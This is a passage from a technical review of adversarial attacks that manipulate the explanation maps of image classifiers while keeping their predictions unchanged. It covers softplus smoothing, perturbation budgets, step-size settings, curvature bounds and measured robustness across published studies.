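The bigger problem is that these second derivatives are zero in many networks. Most image classifiers in this literature use the ReLU function, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is constant on each side of zero: 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is therefore made up of many linear pieces. The gradient map stays constant within each piece and changes abruptly when the image crosses into another.

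Small perturbations can change the explanation map a great deal, but the map's derivative with respect to the input is zero. An update based on the sign of that derivative is therefore also zero, and the loop stays at its starting point.

Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues get around this by replacing ReLU with softplus while they compute the perturbation:

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

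Softplus looks like ReLU with a rounded corner, and the constant $\beta$ sets how sharp the corner is. The slope of softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is a bump around $z=0$. The attacker can use this second derivative to find which units are close to switching on or off and which way to push them.

The attacker makes the substitution only in their own copy of the network, then feeds the finished image to the original ReLU network and checks the explanation and the class. In both papers, the images worked against the original network too.

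A large $\beta$ makes softplus a better approximation of the real network's ReLU, but it also makes the bump in the second derivative very narrow. The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at $z=0$, where it equals $\log(2)/\beta$, which is 0.069 for $\beta=10$ and 0.007 for $\beta=100$. For a unit with $z=0.5$, the second derivative is about 0.07 when $\beta=10$ but about $2\times10^{-20}$ when $\beta=100$, which is too small to be useful in practice. With a large $\beta$, the attacker therefore gets information only about units that are already close to switching.

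Dombrowski and colleagues start with a low value and raise it during the attack:

$$\beta(t)=\beta_0\left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. They usually go from $\beta_0=10$ to $\beta_e=100$, which passes through about 32 at the halfway point. This improved their results slightly, though they write that it isn't essential. For the architecture DenseNet-121 they had to go from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus network produced maps that did not resemble those of the ReLU network. An attacker who ignored that would be optimising against the wrong explanation.

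Some attacks need only first derivatives. Babadi and Karimipour attack heatmaps that compare image patches with a text, and computing these heatmaps involves no gradient. First derivatives are also enough for Brown and Kvinge, whose attack on concept images moves a layer's activations towards a chosen point. Softplus still helps when an attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input. Part of the explanation's derivative then survives in a ReLU network, but it reflects only how making a pixel darker or brighter rescales that pixel's own importance.

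### The cost for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that averages gradients over many versions of the image. It starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, and takes $M$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$E_i(x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x}+\tfrac{k}{M}(x-\bar{x})\Big).$$

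Each step of the attack must compute all $M$ gradients and differentiate through each one. Ghorbani and colleagues used $M=100$ and 300 steps, which makes 30,000 gradients per image, compared with 300 for the same attack on a plain gradient map.

Dombrowski and colleagues reduced this computation by using 30 points and running the attack for only 500 steps. They first checked that with 30 points the importances still added up approximately to the score, as they should with this method. The attack still required 15,000 gradients, compared with 1,500 for their attack on the plain gradient. An attacker could perhaps reduce the computation further by using very few points during the attack and the full number only to check the result.

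The integrated gradients formula also gives the attacker less influence over the explanation. When the image changes by $\delta$, point $k$ on the line moves by only $k\delta/M$. Points near the baseline barely move, and the average point moves about half as far as the image. This may partly explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack of their three main attribution methods.

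An attacker forging a single explanation can easily compute 30,000 gradients. That much computation is a bigger problem for defenders, who may want to attack every image in every round of training. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* trains models to keep their integrated gradients stable, but saves time by reusing images from ordinary attacks on the prediction. Singh and colleagues take only three attack steps per image during training and use a loss based on plain gradients.

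### What counts as a small change?

The perturbation budget is meant to keep the attack unnoticed, or at least to preserve the input's meaning. Researchers measure a perturbation's size in several ways, and each favours a different kind of perturbation.

The most common norm for limiting the perturbation is the largest-change norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, which sets the per-pixel limit in the original optimisation problem. A limit of $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale lets every pixel change by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this norm because it tightly controls how much any single feature can change. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* gives the further reason that it allows the widest range of perturbations for a given $\epsilon$.

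A bound on the Euclidean norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 colour photograph changes by 8/255 in each colour channel, the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of about 12.2, so a Euclidean bound of 8/255 would allow almost no change to the image.

Image size matters too. Singh and colleagues tested predictions on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, with a Euclidean budget of 1.0. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each pixel by about 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. Under the Euclidean norm, the best step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, so the change concentrates on the pixels where the gradient is largest. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, the attacker scales all of it down by the same factor.

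A sparse attack limits how many features change. This suits an attacker who can alter only a few things, such as two or three entries on a loan application. Babadi and Karimipour apply such a limit to images by keeping the $k$ largest entries of the perturbation after each step and setting the rest to zero. Combining this with signed steps seems to be a mistake, though, because the first signed step changes almost every pixel by the same amount. Which pixels stay changed then depends on how the software breaks ties. Ranking the pixels by gradient size would avoid this.

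The two-feature example shows how much the choice of norm can matter. To flip the ranking, an attacker who may change both features has to move each by just over 0.05, a Euclidean distance of about 0.071. An attacker who may change only one feature has to move it by more than 0.1, which also changes the output from 0.90 to about 0.81 if they lower $x_1$, or to about 1.00 if they raise $x_2$. The sparse attack is harder because the attacker can't use one feature to offset the other's effect on the output.

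Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way one can brighten a pixel, and can only swap, add or remove tokens, so the natural limit is a number of edits. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attacks sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, each meant to stand for one concept. The attack searches over tokens, using gradients only to suggest which replacements to try.

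None of these norms captures what people notice. A change of 8 is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, but the largest-change norm is the same for both. Perceptual measures, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), are meant to capture this better. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. Pesce and Wei use it to check that their attacked images stay close to the originals.

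Dombrowski and colleagues also report SSIM, but they set no hard limit on the perturbation, and their loss has no term for its size. The perturbation presumably stays small because the attack starts at the original image and stops after a limited number of steps. This is enough to show that an inconspicuous attack exists, but it makes comparisons harder, because if one explanation changed more than another, the image may also have changed more.

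Comparing explanation methods at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ran a version of Dombrowski and colleagues' attack on several explanation methods. The more faithful methods required larger perturbations, so they would have looked safe at a low enough budget, but the attack could still manipulate them without people noticing.

### Published settings

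The table converts the settings of several attacks to the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The last column is the number of steps times the step size, divided by the budget, which is how many times a pixel could travel the distance from its original value to the edge of the budget. A dash means the attack's description gives no figure or the quantity doesn't apply.

| Attack | Target | Largest change per pixel | Steps | Step size | Travel ÷ budget |
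|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) | Attribution maps | up to 8 | 300 | 0.5 | 19 at a budget of 8 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) | Attribution maps | no fixed limit | 500 to 4,000 | depends on the gradient | – |
| Singh and colleagues (2019), images of 32 × 32 pixels | Integrated gradients | 8 | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Singh and colleagues (2019), flowers of 128 × 128 pixels | Integrated gradients | 8 | 100 | 1 | 12.5 |
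| Brown and Kvinge (2021) | Concept images | 8 | 20 | – | – |
| *Exploiting the Relationship* (2022), CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 8 | 200 | – | – |
| *Exploiting the Relationship* (2022), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Integrated gradients | 76.5 | 200 | – | – |
| *Visual CoT* (2025), mildest level | Image representations | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| *Visual CoT* (2025), most severe level | Image representations | 8 | 500 | 1.2 | 75 |
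| Pesce and Wei (2025) | Attribution maps | checked with SSIM | 1 | – | – |
| Babadi and Karimipour (2026) | CLIP heatmaps | 4 | 400 | – | – |

A budget of 8/255 is the closest thing to a standard, but attacks on explanations that use it run for 20 to 300 steps. Two papers that both report robustness "at 8/255" may therefore have tested their models with very different numbers of steps.

The budget of 76.5 is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change people would certainly see. MNIST digits remain readable because the images are mostly pure black and white, and the budget guarantees only that the image still shows the same digit.

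Dombrowski and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent, where the length of a step depends on the gradient, so their learning rates (from 0.0002 to 0.005) are not comparable with the fixed steps of the other attacks. They also multiply the explanation term of their loss by $10^{11}$. The factor is so large because a map that sums to one over 50,176 pixels has an average value of about 0.00002, and squared differences between such numbers are tiny. Attacks that use signed steps don't need this correction, because the size of a signed step doesn't depend on the scale of the objective.

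Babadi and Karimipour's settings are less clear. Their algorithm takes signed steps but does not clip the perturbation to the budget of 4, so a reproduction would need to add a clip to guarantee that limit. Their comparison with other attacks instead describes 400 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. In the same comparison, they gave the ordinary attacks on predictions a budget of 128 and up to 500 steps. A budget of 128 lets a pixel change by half the brightness range, so we can learn little from those attacks about what an inconspicuous perturbation can do.

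The budget's units also cause confusion, because many programs rescale images before passing them to the network, often by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the brightness range, a budget of 8/255 applied after rescaling allows a change of only 2/255 in the actual image.

### How step size, step count and budget interact

If the attack starts at the original image, the number of steps times the step size must at least equal the budget. Otherwise no pixel can reach the edge of the allowed range, and the real budget is smaller than the reported one. In the two-feature example, where the budget is 0.1, two steps of 0.01 use only 0.02 of it and lead to $(0.98,\,0.92)$, where feature 2 still has an importance of 0.516.

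Steps can also be too large. If the step is at least twice the budget, each update moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, wherever the pixel started. The attack then jumps between corners of the allowed region without trying any points inside it.

The extreme case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* criticises it for not exploring the region sufficiently. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, which may point the wrong way further along. In the two-feature example, the gradient's signs never change, so one step of 0.1 gives the same result as two steps of 0.05. Ghorbani and colleagues also found a single step sufficient against influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. For attribution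 maps, the gradient usually changes direction too often for a single step to work, so their attack on maps takes 300 small steps.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weak when its step size doesn't suit its other settings. The paper tests attacks on the predictions of cybersecurity classifiers that read tables of numbers, with budgets measured in standard deviations of each feature. PGD had been weaker than FGSM in earlier experiments, which is odd because PGD uses much more information. The paper therefore tests ten-step PGD with five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. The attack got stronger as the step size increased, and matched FGSM at 0.05.

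This seems to be because ten steps of 0.02 cover only 0.20, which falls short of the edge for one of the budgets, 0.30. The smallest step size tested that could reach that edge was 0.05, since ten such steps cover 0.50. Clipping leaves an overshooting input exactly on the edge, so the paper's explanation, that clipping keeps the input away from the edge when the budget is small, can't be right.

The paper recommends a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. With steps that small, a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which studies how PGD moves through input space when it attacks predictions, uses 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, so a feature could cover the distance to the edge five times. Ghorbani and colleagues' 300 steps of 0.5 could cover it even more times.

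Changing the budget, step size and number of steps together makes results hard to interpret. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* defines five levels of severity. From the mildest to the most severe, the budget grows from 1 to 8, the step size from 0.2 to 1.2 and the number of steps from 100 to 500. If a model does worse at a higher level, the cause may be the larger budget, the more thorough search or both. An experiment on the effect of the budget should scale the step size with the budget and keep the number of steps fixed.

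### What restarts add

Even a well-tuned attack can end at a perturbation much less effective than the best one within the budget, because the objective has many local peaks and following the gradient leads to a nearby one. The usual remedy is to run the attack several times from different random starting points and keep the best result.

*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* attacks each image five times and reports the average. The average is a reasonable measure of how reliable the attack is, but it overstates how robust the explanation is, because a real attacker would use the most successful attempt. If each run has an independent 30% chance of changing the explanation substantially, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker with five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

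*Geometry Is Not Robustness* runs only one attack per input because it studies how the attack proceeds and doesn't try to find the worst case. One attack is enough for that purpose, but claiming that an explanation is robust requires finding the worst case.

### Attacks that stop too early

If an attack fails, the explanation may be robust or the attack may have been too weak, and the final score alone isn't enough to tell which. How well the attacker tuned the attack hardly matters if it succeeds. Brown and Kvinge distorted concept-based explanations in only 20 steps, though a longer attack might have distorted them more.

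*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) defines explanation robustness using targeted attacks, which push an image's explanation toward that of another image. It measures the distance to the target explanation that remains once the attack has converged, and a larger distance means a more robust explanation. The paper stresses that the distance before the attack does not indicate robustness. Since the distance normally falls as the attack proceeds, stopping early makes the model look more robust than it is.

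In the two-feature example, if the attack stops after one step, the features are tied at 0.5. A researcher who counted how often the top feature loses its place would record no change, even though one more step within the same budget would reverse the ranking.

In the worst case, the attack never changes the image. This happens if a researcher forgets to replace ReLU, or starts at the original image with an objective whose gradient is zero there. The explanation then stays the same, and the model gets a perfect robustness score. A badly chosen $\beta$ causes a milder version of the same error, because the attack may succeed against the softplus network but have little effect on the original ReLU network.

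Several checks can reveal such failures. Ghorbani and colleagues compare their attacks with random noise that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, and an attack that does no better than this noise is not working. Raising the budget should never reduce the best explanation error, since every perturbation allowed at 4 is also allowed at 8. If the error falls, the attack has missed a better perturbation at the larger budget. Researchers can also plot the objective at each step, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* does to show that its attack levelled off before the 20th step. A flat curve shows that more steps of the same kind would add little, but the attack may still be stuck at a local optimum, so it's worth trying other starting points.

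The simplest way to check whether an attack has run for enough steps is to run it for much longer. Singh and colleagues did this for attacks on the prediction of their CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 37.58% after 40 steps, 37.42% after 100 and 37.18% after 500, so running PGD beyond 40 steps barely strengthened the attack. They report no such check for attacks on the explanation, which they ran for 50 steps on the same dataset. The results for predictions don't show that 50 steps were enough, because the attack on explanations uses second derivatives computed through a softplus approximation and could take much longer to converge.

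## Why can an explanation change while the prediction stays the same?

A prediction depends on how high a class score is, while a gradient map shows how steeply that score changes with each input value. Someone who follows a contour path around a round hill stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as they walk, by 90 degrees after a quarter of a lap. An attack on a gradient map similarly moves the input, in a space with one dimension per input value, so that the score stays about the same but the gradient changes direction. If the contours bend sharply, a small change to the input is enough.

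### Slopes change faster than scores

Let $S(x)$ be the score of the predicted class and $H$ its Hessian. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,\qquad S(x+\delta)-S(x)\approx \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues explain fragility with the approximation for the gradient. The approximation for the score helps explain why the prediction can stay the same. Suppose the attacker moves a distance $t$ at right angles to the gradient, in a direction that $H$ stretches by a factor of 10. The gradient changes by $10t$, but the score changes by only $5t^2$ because the term $\nabla S\cdot\delta$ is zero. At $t=0.1$, the gradient changes by 1 and the score by 0.05.

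The attacker also has many directions to choose from. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and holding one score fixed (to first order) rules out only one direction. Holding the scores of 1,000 classes fixed rules out at most 1,000. $H$ may have little effect in most of the remaining directions, but the attacker needs only a few where its effect is large.

In a linear model, $S(x)=w\cdot x$, the Hessian is zero, which is why its gradient map is immune.

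### The dimension argument

High dimension alone can make predictions fragile, even in linear models. To see how dimension affects explanations, Ghorbani and colleagues add the smallest possible amount of non-linearity, a single unit $S=\phi(w\cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth function such as softplus. The relative change in the slope for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i}=\frac{\phi''(w\cdot x)}{\phi'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta).$$

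Small changes to many features can add up to a large value of $w\cdot\delta$. If the attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length one and its $d$ weights have equal absolute size, each weight has size $1/\sqrt d$ and the sum is $\sqrt d$. So $w\cdot\delta$ is $10\epsilon$ for 100 inputs and about $388\epsilon$ for the photograph.

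However, the right-hand side of the formula is the same for every feature, so all the slopes grow or shrink by the same factor. Their ranking cannot change, and a map that sums to one doesn't change at all. For example, a unit might have 100 inputs, a logistic $\phi$ and an output of 0.90. An attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers every slope by about 23% and raises the output to 0.92, but the heatmap looks exactly the same. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the best direction for attacking this model's explanation is also the best direction for attacking its prediction.

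The growth with dimension also depends on how the weights are distributed and how the budget scales. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is 1 however many inputs there are. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the input vector has a fixed norm, so a typical pixel value shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. If the budget shrinks at the same rate, the growth cancels out.

They found that the explanations of CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 input values, were harder to attack than those of ImageNet photographs, and they take this as support for the dimension argument. But they used a different network for each dataset, so dimension may not be the cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that in convolutional networks with random weights, the gradient very probably changes little within a small ball around the input. High dimension therefore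 doesn't make gradients unstable by itself, though trained networks may behave differently from random ones.

Training can also reduce the sum of absolute slopes on which the argument depends. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks under an objective closely related to adversarial training. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks, this training favours classifiers for which that sum is small on average. They wanted to explain why such classifiers have heatmaps with few bright pixels, and their result doesn't show that the heatmaps are stable.

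### What a second layer adds

A network with one hidden layer has the score $S=\sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ and the gradient

$$\nabla S=\sum_j v_j\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j.$$

The map is now a mixture of the patterns $w_j$, in proportions that depend on the input. An attacker can change the ranking of the features by strengthening one pattern and weakening another, and can choose the two changes so that their effects on the score cancel. The two-feature model $x_1x_2$ is a network of this kind, since it equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. The attack on it reversed the contribution of the pattern $(1,-1)$ to the map and left the contribution of $(1,1)$ unchanged.

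Ghorbani and colleagues work out the case where the patterns are at right angles. A step of fixed length changes the gradient most when it follows the single pattern with the largest value of $|v_j\,\phi''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. The score changes most along the gradient, which mixes all the patterns, so the two directions differ. If $h$ patterns contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the directions is $1/\sqrt h$, which gives an angle of 45 degrees for two patterns and 84 degrees for a hundred.

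### Measured angles

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle in a trained network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced ReLU with softplus and retrained the network, which kept its accuracy of 73%. For each image, they compared the gradient with the direction in which a small step changes the gradient most (the first singular vector of $H$). They made a similar comparison for influence functions on 200 photographs of flowers. They present the angles as histograms, without averages, and conclude that the two directions are "generally orthogonal", meaning that the angle between them is usually close to 90 degrees.

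Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are typically within about one degree of a right angle, so this result doesn't require any special structure in the network. It still helps an attacker, because the small step that most damages the explanation hardly affects the score. But the measurement covers only one direction per image and very small steps, whereas a real attack takes hundreds of steps and both directions can change along the way.

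### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on the hill but with many more dimensions. The gradient at any point is at right angles to this surface. If the attacker keeps the score constant, the image moves along the surface, and the gradient changes direction only where the surface curves.

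Curvature measures how fast the normal turns. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, so moving 0.2 along a circle of radius 1 turns the normal by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 2 radians (115 degrees). A surface with many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its principal curvatures measure this bending.

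Let $n(x)=\nabla S(x)/\lVert\nabla S(x)\rVert$ be the gradient scaled to length one, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For a network with softplus activations and two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, the theorem is

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on the patch of surface inside a small ball around $p$. The theorem assumes that this patch is connected and that the gradient's length on it never falls below some positive number. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on that number.

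The proof connects this to the Hessian argument. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian's effect along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so the same Hessian bends the surface more where the gradient is shorter. The theorem therefore needs a minimum gradient length.

Similar images can have very different explanations if the surface curves sharply. The shortest path between them along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line. Low curvature guarantees a stable explanation over short paths, but high curvature doesn't guarantee a large change. A successful attack still gives a lower bound on the curvature. If the normal turns by 90 degrees along a path of length 0.5, the left-hand side of the theorem is $\sqrt2$, so the curvature must reach at least 2.8 somewhere on the patch.

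Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They found notably more curvature in the directions where a decision boundary lies closest to the image than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. These results fit the idea that an attacker can find sharply curved directions that random noise mostly misses. The evidence is indirect, because a decision boundary is where two classes have equal scores, while the surface in the theorem runs through the image itself.

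### What beta does, and what happens with ReLU

The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound on the curvature. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound grows without limit, because the surfaces of a ReLU network have kinks where its linear pieces meet. The theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network, but it is a reason to try smoothing the activations as a defence.

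The value of $\beta$ means little without the weights. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that rescaling the weights and biases can turn a network with $\beta=10$ into one with $\beta=1$ that computes exactly the same function. But training does not seem to undo the smoothing this way. When they trained small CIFAR-10 networks from scratch without weight decay, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 reduced the size of the Hessian from 504 to 59, while the weights and the accuracy barely changed. The correlation between gradient maps before and after adding random noise rose from 0.34 to 0.61. This supports the link between a smaller Hessian and more stable gradient maps, although random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

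The same paper also gives a bound that does not require the score to stay constant:

$$\lVert\nabla S(x)-\nabla S(x')\rVert\le H^{*}L,$$

where $H^{*}$ is an upper limit on the size of the Hessian and $L$ is the length of any path from $x$ to $x'$. On a straight path, $L$ is simply the Euclidean size of the perturbation. This is closer to real attacks, which usually let the scores drift a little.

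For ReLU networks, the paper counts kinks instead. Its example is

$$S=\operatorname{relu}\!\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)+\operatorname{relu}\!\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Each line of constant output has two kinks, and the gradient turns by 45 degrees at each. On the line where the output is 0.1, the kinks are 0.14 apart, so moving the input slightly farther than that along the line can turn the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the output.

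In general, the squared change in the gradient is at most $P^2$ times the number of kinks on the path, where $P$ is the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. But the gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than $P$, so the squared change can never exceed $4P^2$, and the first bound adds nothing once the path has four or more kinks. A perturbation of a photograph probably crosses far more than four in a deep network.

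### Which explanations the theory covers

The curvature theorem applies to the plain gradient map. The Hessian also affects gradient × input and integrated gradients, because both use gradients, but these methods depend directly on the input too. Even in a linear model, gradient × input gives feature $i$ the importance $w_ix_i$, which changes by $w_i\delta_i$ under attack. The linear model's immunity is therefore specific to the plain gradient. Concept activation vectors use the gradient with respect to a layer's activations, so a similar argument should apply from that layer onwards, but the theorem does not cover them.

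It also leaves out layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network using its own rules instead of derivatives. Dombrowski and colleagues left a theory of such methods to future work, although their attack also succeeded against LRP. In the 2020 experiments with random noise, LRP maps from an ordinary network kept a correlation of 0.91 with the originals, compared with 0.32 for gradient maps. A method that resists random noise can evidently still be vulnerable to a targeted attack.

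Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, point out that the choice of output matters too. They explain the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score. The second derivatives are then generally not zero even in a ReLU network, because the gradient is

$$\nabla\log p_i=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_k),$$

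where $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Within one linear piece of the network, the gradients of the raw scores are constant but the probabilities still change. With two classes, this only rescales the map, as in the one-unit model. With three or more, it can change the map's shape. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs to replace ReLU with softplus. But these derivatives contain no information about nearby kinks, so an attack that relies on them could miss large changes.

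Their main theoretical claim is that a larger learning rate, the step size used in training, leads to lower curvature with respect to the input. They argue that large steps can't settle in a sharply curved valley of the training loss, and that the curvature with respect to the weights limits the curvature with respect to the input. The proof has a gap, because it compares upper limits, and a model with a higher limit can still have lower curvature. The experiments are more convincing. On a small subset of ImageNet, a higher learning rate reduced the average distance between original and attacked maps (each scaled to length one) from 0.61 (an angle of about 35 degrees) to 0.10 (about 6 degrees) for the network ResNet-50. But the attack took only ten steps, and a longer one might have moved the maps further.

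The stability of maps made from attention weights depends on entropy rather than curvature. Many transformer models use these weights to decide how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. In most transformers, the weights are positive and sum to one, and entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the limit on how far an attack can move the weights depends on the lowest entropy the layer can reach. If a layer can produce only nearly equal weights, no perturbation can change the map much. Higher learning rates stabilise gradient maps, but they also lower this minimum entropy, which can make attention maps easier to manipulate.

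## How far do attribution maps move under attack?

A sharply curved output surface makes an attack possible, but only experiments can show how much real maps change. A fair experiment compares the attack with random noise of the same size. If the noise changes the map almost as much, the attack's optimisation adds little.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. For all three methods, random noise at a budget of 8 was enough that, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The optimised attacks reduced this overlap further, and integrated gradients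 was the most robust of the three methods.

These 1,000 pixels make up about 2% of a photograph, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them by chance. A noisy map with an overlap near 30% still has a lot in common with the original. Ghorbani and colleagues also saw in the pictures that noise disturbed small pockets of the map but left its overall shape mostly intact.

Noise had much less effect on influence functions, which explain predictions using training examples. Ghorbani and colleagues took a pretrained Inception v3 network, trained its last layer on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, and attacked 200 test photographs. Their single-step attack aimed to lower the influence of the top three training images. At a budget of 8, only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five, on average, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially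 uncorrelated. Random noise at a slightly larger budget, about 10, still left a rank correlation of 0.8, so most of the damage here came from optimising the perturbation. In one example, the network still recognised a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran targeted attacks on six explanation methods for the image classifier VGG-16, using 100 images for each method. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during backpropagation) and pattern attribution (which multiplies the weights by learned patterns). For all six, the attacked maps closely resembled the targets, while the model's outputs barely changed. Results were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the attack also worked on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Random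 changes to a photograph of a dog would not produce the heatmap of a particular cat, so noise can't explain these results.

### What random noise does by itself

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) repeated the noise test on ResNet-50 with about 500 ImageNet photographs. They also scored the maps more leniently, counting a top pixel of the noisy map as kept if it lay within three pixels of an original top pixel both horizontally and vertically.

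| Method | Top pixels kept | Top pixels kept, lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38% | 79% |
| Gradient × input | 33% | 78% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% |
| GradientSHAP | 23% | 65% |
| LRP | 10% | 25% |

For most methods, then, noise seems to move the top pixels only a short distance. But even an unrelated map could score well on the lenient count. If its 1,000 top pixels lay at random positions, the squares around them would cover about 60% of the photograph, so it could score about 60%. Real maps are more clustered, which lowers the chance level, but a score of 79% is still less impressive than it looks.

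The ranking of methods also conflicts with other experiments. Integrated gradients kept fewer pixels than the plain gradient, although they had resisted optimised attacks best on SqueezeNet. LRP came last, although its maps had stayed far more stable than gradient maps in the 2020 noise experiments on CIFAR-10. Differences in the networks, the LRP rules and the scores may all have contributed to these conflicts. GradientSHAP has the further disadvantage that it samples random baselines, so it can give different maps for the same image.

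The effect of noise varies by dataset. Kamath and colleagues measured how many of integrated gradients' top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100 on small greyscale images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, 75% remained after noise and about 40% after the top-$k$ attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, 54% remained after noise and about 40% after the attack. The attack therefore displaced about 35 percentage points more of the top pixels than noise did on the digits, and about 14 more on the clothes. On photographs of flowers, 82% of the top 1,000 pixels remained after noise. Between 4% and 45% remained after the attack in a few examples that Kamath and colleagues show, though they point out that the most important pixels were still within the flower.

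Attacks on a model's prediction may also leave the coarse shape of its attribution map unchanged. In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) attacked the predictions of the classifier EfficientNetV2-B0 on a subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under the one-step FGSM and to 45.50% under an iterated version. They compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and LIME with outlines of the objects, and the agreement hardly changed. They suspect that their scores are too insensitive to detect the attack, and they may be right, since a map can change a great deal inside an object's outline without affecting such a score.

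### A one-step attack on two networks

Pesce and Wei published their black-box attack, eXIAA, in 2025. It starts by asking the classifier for its second choice. If the image shows a dog and the runner-up is "cat", the attacker takes the picture that the classifier most confidently calls a cat and requests its explanation. The attacker then selects the colour values in the cat picture with the highest positive importance, and blends them into the same positions in the dog picture:

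$$\hat{x}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\bar{x},$$

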